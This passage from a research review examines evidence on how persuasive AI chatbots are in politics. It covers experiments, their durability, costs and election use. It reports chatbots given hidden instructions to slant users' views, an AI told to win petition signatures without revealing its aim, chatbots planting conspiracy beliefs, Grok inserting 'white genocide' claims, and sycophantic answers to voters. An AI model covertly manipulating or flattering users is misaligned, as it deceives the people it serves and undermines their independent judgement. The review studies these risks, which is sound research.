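Some evidence suggests that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had basic information about the person it was debating, but not reliably so without it. In the American election study, chatbots that responded to a participant's own concerns also changed more minds. But those responses were not randomly assigned, so, as with Gemini's appeals to fear, they may not have caused the difference.

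Overall, personal details of the kind a campaign might buy seem to make AI only slightly more persuasive. But the chatbots without personal data were still adapting to some extent, since any chatbot can react to what a person has just typed. Researchers also gave the models only a short profile. An assistant with years of someone's private messages might have much more to work with.

### Larger and newer models

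Predictions of superhuman persuasion usually assume that AI will become more persuasive as it becomes more capable. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this assumption by comparing models trained with very different amounts of computing power. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the best models of early 2025 would score about 14 points instead of 10.6.

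Among commercial models, however, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the later version's post-training, and that change increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was projected to. A forecast based on size alone could therefore be far too low.

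Chen and colleagues compared chatbots using models from four companies with video campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to a chatbot, a video or a control group. The chatbots and videos argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against a $15 federal minimum wage. The table shows by how many percentage points each raised the share of people who took its side.

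| Persuader | In-state tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

These figures count people, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's points on a scale. The minimum-wage figure for the video is less reliable than the others, because a technical fault left the screen blank and the researchers had to adapt an estimate from an earlier experiment.

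All four models were clearly more persuasive than the videos. The order of the models is less certain because most of the gaps are within the margin of error, but Claude also ranked first and Grok last in a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer versions of most of the models. None of the models in the first experiment refused to argue the side it was given, so safety training was no obstacle.

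In an earlier study involving the same three researchers, an older version of Claude had done no better than a campaign video. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. That is plausible, but a change in post-training could have produced the same improvement. The comparison with advertising also needs care because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot and required the participant to type replies. A campaign can show a short video to people who would never agree to such a conversation.

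### Paid attention and a willing listener

The researchers in these studies took steps to ensure that participants were attentive. In the experiments on 707 issues, they turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. In the contest with experts, they paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded those who failed an engagement check. These are sensible ways to measure how persuasive a conversation can be, but they remove the bored, distracted and uncooperative people a real campaign would have to deal with.

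Payment can't fully explain why participants kept talking. In the experiments on 707 issues, they could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Many evidently found the conversation interesting, though they had already chosen to take part in a study that might involve talking to an AI.

Participants may also have said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Those in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made some more obliging and others more resistant (Nature Asia, 2025). But when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the contest with experts, 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points remained, which suggests that a wish to please does not explain the whole effect.

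No one argued the other side during these conversations, either. The experiments measure the effect of one side having a person's full attention for several minutes. That is closer to a monopoly on persuasion than to an election campaign, where people hear competing arguments.

AI had its largest effects on people who initially disagreed with it, who are also the people a campaign most needs to convert. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that opposition supporters will be especially hard to draw into a conversation. They also found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, so people who would refuse to talk to a chatbot may also be harder to persuade. In ordinary use, the effect on a population is much smaller than in these experiments because most people never have such a conversation.

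## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

A campaign gains very little from changing someone's opinion if that person doesn't act on it or has returned to their old view a month later. Controlling a society would take more, because most people would have to act against their inclinations and keep doing so. Chatbots can get people to sign petitions and donate small sums, but most of the opinion change they produce fades within weeks.

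### Real petitions

The largest test of whether AI persuasion leads to action is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the welfare of mother pigs. Each cause had a real petition and an organisation supporting it. Most participants then talked to an AI model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim, while a control group talked to one about a neutral subject such as recycling. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

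The researchers counted people as having signed the petition only if, after agreeing to sign, they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, consented to updates from the organisation and clicked a button to sign. People could stop at any point. The researchers did not keep the names and addresses, so they could not check later whether these were real. This is still stronger evidence than in Google DeepMind's study of Gemini, which recorded only whether people said they would sign.

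The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 responses) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses). The second experiment took place six months later, but the researchers had also changed some of the causes and most of the instructions, so the larger figure doesn't show that AI had improved.

The AI had less effect when people were asked to give up more money or effort. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation about 8 pence more than the control group, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the persuasive AI group made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition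 about child poverty. The measures use different units, so they can't be strictly ranked, but they offer little sign that AI can easily get people to make sacrifices.

Other studies found no change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed what participants did when money was at stake. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org changed the text of petitions but not how they fared. The tool only helped users write and did not talk to potential signers, so this result is compatible with the British one.

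### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the best way to change people's minds is also the best way to get their signatures. Their first experiment tested 15 combinations of five AI models and three kinds of persuasive instruction. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which could also be due to chance.

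These correlations compare ways of persuading rather than individual people, so someone whose view had changed may still have been more likely to sign. They are also imprecise because there were so few combinations and strategies. The true correlations could be as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second.

Factual arguments were effective at changing opinions but no better than other approaches at getting people to act. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures.

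| Strategy in the second experiment | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| AI chooses freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people from small pledges to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

A likely reason is that the AI affected two different groups. It affected opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and signing mostly among those who had. A resident who already wants the tram line but hasn't got round to telling the council may need only a reminder and a link, whereas an opponent needs a reason to change sides and may still not care enough to write.

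Mobilising supporters can have serious political effects. If a chatbot prompts 5,000 residents to write in favour of the tram, the council may build it, and may also conclude that public opinion has shifted even though no opponent has changed sides. But this falls well short of control, because someone who signs a petition they already agreed with has given up only a minute of their time.

They also sign only once, straight after the conversation, whereas a person who complies with a demanding rule must comply again the next day. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, is a rare test of whether people keep acting. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and let them choose again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on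 this second decision.

### How long new opinions last

Some of the earliest evidence suggested that AI could change minds for a long time. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and a chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that belief in that study fell by 22% of its starting level and that the reduction was still there two months later.

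Later trials confirmed that AI can weaken such beliefs, but the evidence that the effect lasts was more mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), believers began at about 81 on a 100-point scale, and a conversation lowered this by about 12.5 points compared with a control group. A single message tailored to the person lowered it by about 10, so most of the immediate effect did not depend on having a conversation.

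In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot had little evidence available, and belief fell by only about 7 points. The researchers then tested whether the conversations had made people less suspicious of later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations slightly lowered belief in conspiracies generally, but had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

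The chatbot's advantage over ordinary text may also be temporary. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared AI conversations with a textbook passage as ways to correct false beliefs about psychology. The conversations reduced these beliefs more than the passage did at first and after ten days, but not after two months. At two months, both groups still held the false beliefs less strongly than people who had chatted about something else.

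AI can plant conspiracy beliefs as well as remove them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about, and both kinds of conversation changed beliefs as intended. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, which also had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, whereas debunking improved the posts a great deal. A planted belief may therefore last only if people don't hear the other side, and may spread less than its effect on opinion would suggest.

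Changes in policy views seem to fade faster than the changes in belief in the 2024 study, perhaps because people keep hearing competing arguments about taxes or immigration but seldom hear a new defence of an old conspiracy theory. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the effects of partisan news fade. They showed Americans an article or video from Fox News or its liberal rival MSNBC, then asked which of nine technology companies regulators should break up. The table shows the change in the average number of companies chosen, compared with people who saw something about food. It also includes the long follow-up to the contest between AI and human persuaders run by Hackenburg and colleagues.

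| Message | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC video | +0.49 companies | +0.23 | 1 week |
| MSNBC article | +0.17 companies | +0.24 | 1 week |
| Fox News video | −0.31 companies | −0.11 (could be zero) | 1 week |
| Fox News article | −0.21 companies | About zero | 1 week |
| AI conversation | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Human conversation | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) | 5 to 10 months |

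The news results are erratic, and fewer than half of those who read the articles came back a week later. Still, they show that a single article or clip can have some effect that lasts more than a day. Baum and colleagues cite an earlier study of newspaper opinion pieces in which about half the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted for up to a month.

The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. The AI retained 14% of its original effect and the humans retained 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people accept a chatbot's rapid stream of claims without thinking and then forget them unusually quickly.

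Suppose 10,000 people talk to the tram chatbot a month before the vote, and support among them rises from 40% to 49%, a gain of 900 supporters. If about a third of the effect lasts until polling day, as in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, support falls to 43% and the gain to 300. If 60% of those 300 vote, the campaign gets 180 votes from 10,000 conversations. To gain 900 supporters on polling day, it would need to hold 30,000 conversations a month before the vote, or 10,000 just before it.

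### Whether repetition adds up

A campaign that wants lasting support could keep talking to people, but how much it would gain depends on whether the third of the effect that survives the first month keeps fading. Suppose the chatbot talks to the same people every month, and each conversation adds 9 points. The total soon stops growing if two-thirds of whatever remains disappears each month, but it keeps climbing if the surviving third is permanent.

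| Conversations so far | Total effect if fading continues (points) | Total effect if a third is permanent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 42 |

The two patterns look identical after one month, so a study with a single follow-up can't tell them apart. The true pattern probably lies between the two. If the AI's 12.9-point effect on British policies had kept shrinking by two-thirds a month, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. If a third had been permanent, about 4.3 points would have remained, but the measured effect was 1.9 points, with a margin of error reaching only to 3.3. Both columns also make the generous assumption that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. By then, the people easiest to persuade may already have changed their minds, and the best arguments are no longer new.

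Direct evidence on repetition is weak. In another experiment, Baum and colleagues randomly assigned some people to read partisan articles about legalising marijuana in two successive weeks, and found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one. But no combination of articles had more than 148 readers, so the effect of two Fox articles could have been almost six times that of one, or large in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated that even if a second article worked as well as the first, detecting its effect would take about 11,000 to 33,000 people, depending on the design. Earlier studies they review disagree. One found that a second exposure adds something, though less than the first, and another found that it adds nothing.

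The same test should be easier with AI, because its effects on opinion are larger. The number of people needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a conversation moves opinion three times as much as an article, about 1,200 people might be enough instead of 11,000.

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. The study can't show whether persuasion accumulates, because there was no comparison group that had only one conversation, and the researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to win them over to a set position. The 770 were also the most persistent of the 2,644 people who had registered. In a field experiment closer to ordinary use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political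 views* (2026), two months of arguments slipped into other conversations changed opinions very little.

Repeated use might instead change how much people rely on AI. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real, with and without a chatbot's help, over a month. Discussing an item with the chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement of new items was 15.3% worse than at the start. The study was small, and the chatbot was meant to lead people to the truth. If larger studies find the same decline, repeated use of a chatbot meant to mislead could leave people less able to spot its next false claim on their own, even if none of its earlier arguments had a lasting effect.

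## How often AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the researchers start the political conversation. In ordinary use, somebody who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet may never mention politics. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise the subject or have the chatbot raise it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The New York Times reported this within days.

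### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built a working chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 1,100 enrolled, or 4,423 people. The main experiment included 3,160 of the more active participants.

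For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to a version with a hidden instruction and the other 1,738 to an unmodified version. Over the next eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The hidden instruction concerned universal basic income, which means regular, unconditional cash payments to every person. The chatbot argued for it with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. If a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot could add one or two sentences making its case. It could do this only once per conversation, and only where the sentences fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because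 it is easy to bring up when people ask everyday questions about work and money.

At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income. The researchers then randomly chose some of those with the unmodified chatbot to have one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

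| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, if people had voted on $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The stealth effect of 0.034 is barely statistically significant in a test that looked only for movement in the intended direction. It is indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no measure in the last row. The researchers also asked one of the questions every week and detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was building up.

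The timing of the questions favours the overt conversation, because people answered straight after it, whereas those in the stealth group might have last seen the chatbot's argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted. If about a third had lasted, as in the American election study by Lin and colleagues, the overt conversation would still have had more than three times the effect of the stealth persuasion.

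### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes raised the figure to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still had not mentioned basic income to the other 40%. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

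The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Some mentions were barely arguments, because the chatbot often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before expressing doubts about it. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who saw at least one real argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

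The tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion therefore has two causes. Missing about half the audience halved the effect, and weaker messages reduced the remaining effect by a factor of about five. Velez and colleagues stress in their summary that persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use, but on these figures the weaker messages mattered more.

One likely reason for that weakness is that the stealth chatbot said little about basic income. The sentences mentioning it came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. Someone who reads two sentences about basic income at the end of an answer about tax has received a message, but hasn't had the long, fact-filled conversation that works so well in experiments. The stealth chatbot reached almost nobody in the sense of drawing them into that kind of conversation.

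Forgetting probably contributed too. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the average. These participants were not randomly selected, so the difference could have another cause. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Even 1.9 is very few, so we can't infer much from this about the effect of dozens of repetitions.

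A pilot during the first four weeks shows that a hidden instruction to a chatbot can change people's opinions when they actually discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For a random half, it argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after about nine, which could be due to chance.

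### The cost to the provider

People in the stealth group were more likely than those who had used the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 each). On a five-point scale, willingness to keep using the chatbot fell by 0.14 points while opinions on basic income moved by only 0.05, so a company that tried this might lose more goodwill than it gained in influence.

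That cost is less certain than it looks, because it is based on what people said they would do. During the eight weeks, the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the chatbot about as much. But they were paid to use it, which gave them a reason to stay. The researchers had also warned all participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert to bias than ordinary users.

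A company could argue more forcefully, but users would find that easier to spot. People rated the overt conversation 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them. Velez and colleagues point out that even hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions and watch for a political shift.

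### Why the true effect could be smaller or larger

Several features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than usual. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking, the home page nudged them towards economics, and few of them had strong feelings about basic income. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a major election.

Other features of the study limited how persuasive the chatbot was. The researchers kept the instruction mild to avoid arousing suspicion. They also didn't train the models to persuade, although such training had made some models much more persuasive in the experiments on 707 issues. A determined company could train its model to persuade, or slant the sources the model draws on. Its users would also have relied on its chatbot for years rather than weeks.

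Even a 1-point shift, if real, could matter. In the referendum heading for 50.2% to 49.8%, suppose a quarter of voters used the same chatbot. Changing the votes of 1% of them would switch 0.25% of all votes, enough to reverse the result. The experiment can't rule out a shift that small, though voters in a real referendum would also hear from both campaigns. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that a company could quietly turn a large minority into a majority by changing its chatbot's instructions.

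### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports how often users did so in 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September, about six weeks before the congressional elections.

| What the conversation involved | Share | Number in 250,000 |
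|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. The timing would help a persuader, because opinions changed that day have no time to fade before the vote. Most users wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters have no firm opinion on these contests, so a biased chatbot might have more influence there than in a presidential race.

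Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed Anthropic's data for April and May and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. This is far below September's 5.75%, mainly because the September figure includes all conversations that touched on politics, while this one includes only those primarily about it. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

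A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. In the basic income experiment, the subject came up in 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations but reached 60% of its members, because each had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations concerned elections and every user were equally likely to have one, about 28% of people with 65 conversations would have at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because a few enthusiasts probably account for many of the conversations about elections. The same calculation also overestimates the reach of the basic income arguments, giving 89% instead of the actual 60%.

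Claude's users may not be typical either. Surveys in March and April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that only 3% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the previous week. However, the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built had different users and gave a similar result. About 0.7% of its conversations between early August and late September concerned the midterms.

Journalists have easily found voters who consult chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson explained his political principles and asked how the Senate candidates compared. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote.

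Other chatbots have recommended candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when a Los Angeles voter asked Claude how to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor, it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

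These stories are compatible with Anthropic's figures, since one conversation in 10,000 can still add up to many voters when millions of people use chatbots. But these voters sought help, and a chatbot that gives people what they ask for may strengthen their opinions more than it changes them. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select points that reinforce a person's existing leaning, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

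### Why reach usually matters more

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 essay, argues that research has focused on how persuasive messages are, although their reach varies far more. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

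The size of an audience can matter more than the persuasiveness of the message. If an ordinary video about the tram line wins over one in a thousand of its 500,000 viewers, it gains 500 supporters. A video that is three times as persuasive but has only 10,000 viewers gains 30. Experiments with chatbots fit this pattern, since the most persuasive set-up in the experiments on 707 issues had less than twice the average effect, a difference that a larger audience could outweigh.

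Long conversations also have limited room to become more persuasive. The overt conversation about basic income shifted support by 21 percentage points, and no shift can exceed 100, so a perfect persuader could do at most about five times as well. Short messages have much more room to improve because they now have almost no effect. A future AI that could do with two sentences what now takes ten minutes would weaken the essay's argument considerably.

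The argument also leaves out the trade-off between reach and persuasiveness found in the basic income experiment. Slipping the message into everyday conversations reached people who would never have asked about the subject, but the message had to be so short that it had little effect.

### The price of a persuaded voter

In a May 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues estimated that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. They calculated these figures by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance of changing that person's mind for at least five weeks.

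For advertising, Chen and colleagues used YouTube videos that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the cost at about $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each. In the researchers' tuition experiment, a video had the same lasting effect as the chatbot, about 5 percentage points. They assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. One viewer in 2,000 would then change sides, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

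A chatbot conversation costs more to arrange. The team tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

These prices assume that the conversation's full 5-point lasting effect holds outside the experiment, so that one person in 20 changes sides. The $53 figure includes people who typed only one message. Excluding them would raise it to about $73.

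AI comes out cheaper, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the model reduces the effect of the advertisements by 99% and doesn't reduce the effect of the conversations. The remaining 1% was the lowest answer in their expert survey, where the median was 14%. Choosing it is cautious if the aim is to avoid underestimating AI, but it makes the comparison with advertising unreliable. The next table keeps their costs and changes only how much of each effect remains outside the experiment.

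| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertising | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertising, 100% for AI (the preprint) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 1% for advertising, 50% for AI | $100 | $96 to $147 |
| 14% for advertising, 100% for AI | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341 to $526 |

By the experts' median estimate for advertising, ads are about seven to ten times cheaper than AI, even if the AI conversations lose none of their effect. Conversations probably keep more of their effect than ads do, because typing replies requires attention. But people who answered the Meta ads engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific did, so assuming no loss is generous to AI.

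A campaign can also get the lowest AI price for only a limited number of people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes under the preprint's pessimistic assumption.

The prices are already dated because newer models have outperformed campaign videos in experiments, which would make AI cheaper per voter if the gains last as well as earlier ones did. The Journal of Experimental Political Science published the study in 2026. Estimates often change between preprint and publication, so anyone quoting a price should check it against the published version.

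The model also describes an outside campaign that has to buy people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has that attention, and could add a hidden instruction to the chatbot for almost nothing. The main drawbacks for the company would be driving users away and the damage if somebody found out.

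## What elections and covert influence campaigns show

Elections are a natural place to look for persuasion outside experiments, because campaigns spend huge sums trying to change votes. Before AI, most of that effort changed very few votes. In the American midterms of November 2026, campaigns used AI to make advertisements and to text with voters, and neither use seems to have had a large effect. But the evidence is too crude to rule out an effect that could decide a close race.

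### Campaigning before AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. In a typical experiment, a random group of voters received letters, phone calls or doorstep visits, and researchers compared their choice of candidate with that of voters the campaign had not contacted. Forty of the experiments came from earlier research, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door.

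"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018) drew on 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice was zero. It gave the same estimate for television and online advertising, based on less evidence. Campaigns can still raise turnout, and a candidate can win or lose votes by changing position, which these experiments did not test.

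Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard most of what they care to remember, and most of them choose by party label. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters had no party label to go by. The AI experiments fit this pattern, since chatbots swayed people much more on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the choice between Harris and Trump.

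Campaign contact many months before a general election often changed people's stated choice at first, but the effect faded before they voted. The same methods usually had no effect, even at first, when used close to election day. A campaign that tests its messages in the spring can therefore find a large effect that disappears by November.

Working America found one way round this by running experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voters responded. It then concentrated on those voters, who remained persuadable until election day. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The method was expensive and worked only in some elections. AI could make it cheaper, because a chatbot that talks to thousands of people a day can easily try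 different arguments on randomly chosen groups.

Political advertisements have small effects even on people who definitely watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, run over eight months, that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans. Participants watched either one or two campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then answered a short survey.

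On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about −0.7 to 2.1. The true effect could therefore be zero or about two votes per hundred viewers, before any fading over time.

A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Coppock and colleagues looked for these by comparing attacks with positive advertisements, Democrats with Republicans, and swing states with other states, and found little difference. The largest shift in the intended direction was 0.43 on the five-point scale, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight errors without changing any conclusion. In another week, ratings moved by nearly 0.5 in the wrong direction. Chance alone will produce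 a few striking results among 59 fairly small experiments, so someone who heard only about the most successful one would overestimate how well the advertisement worked.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) went further and measured votes. They randomly assigned where advertisements would appear and displayed them more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share across precincts was again small, and the estimate was reasonably precise.

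### AI in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective.

The Republicans' defeat is poor evidence on this point, because they might have lost by more without the advertisements. The spending figure is also weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. Viewers see an AI-generated advertisement much as they see any other, and they can't argue with it or ask it questions. AI may make the advertisement cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to pay to show it.

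AI text conversations are closer to the experiments in which chatbots did so well. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026) that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that number by July.

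Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos builds its chatbots entirely from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. That probably reduces the risk of invented claims, but it may leave the chatbots with fewer facts to offer than the models that beat champion debaters. The chatbots also record what voters care about, so a campaign can learn from a conversation even if it doesn't change the voter's mind.

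Even candidates who dislike AI have tried it in their campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used chatbots to text voters, although Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want.

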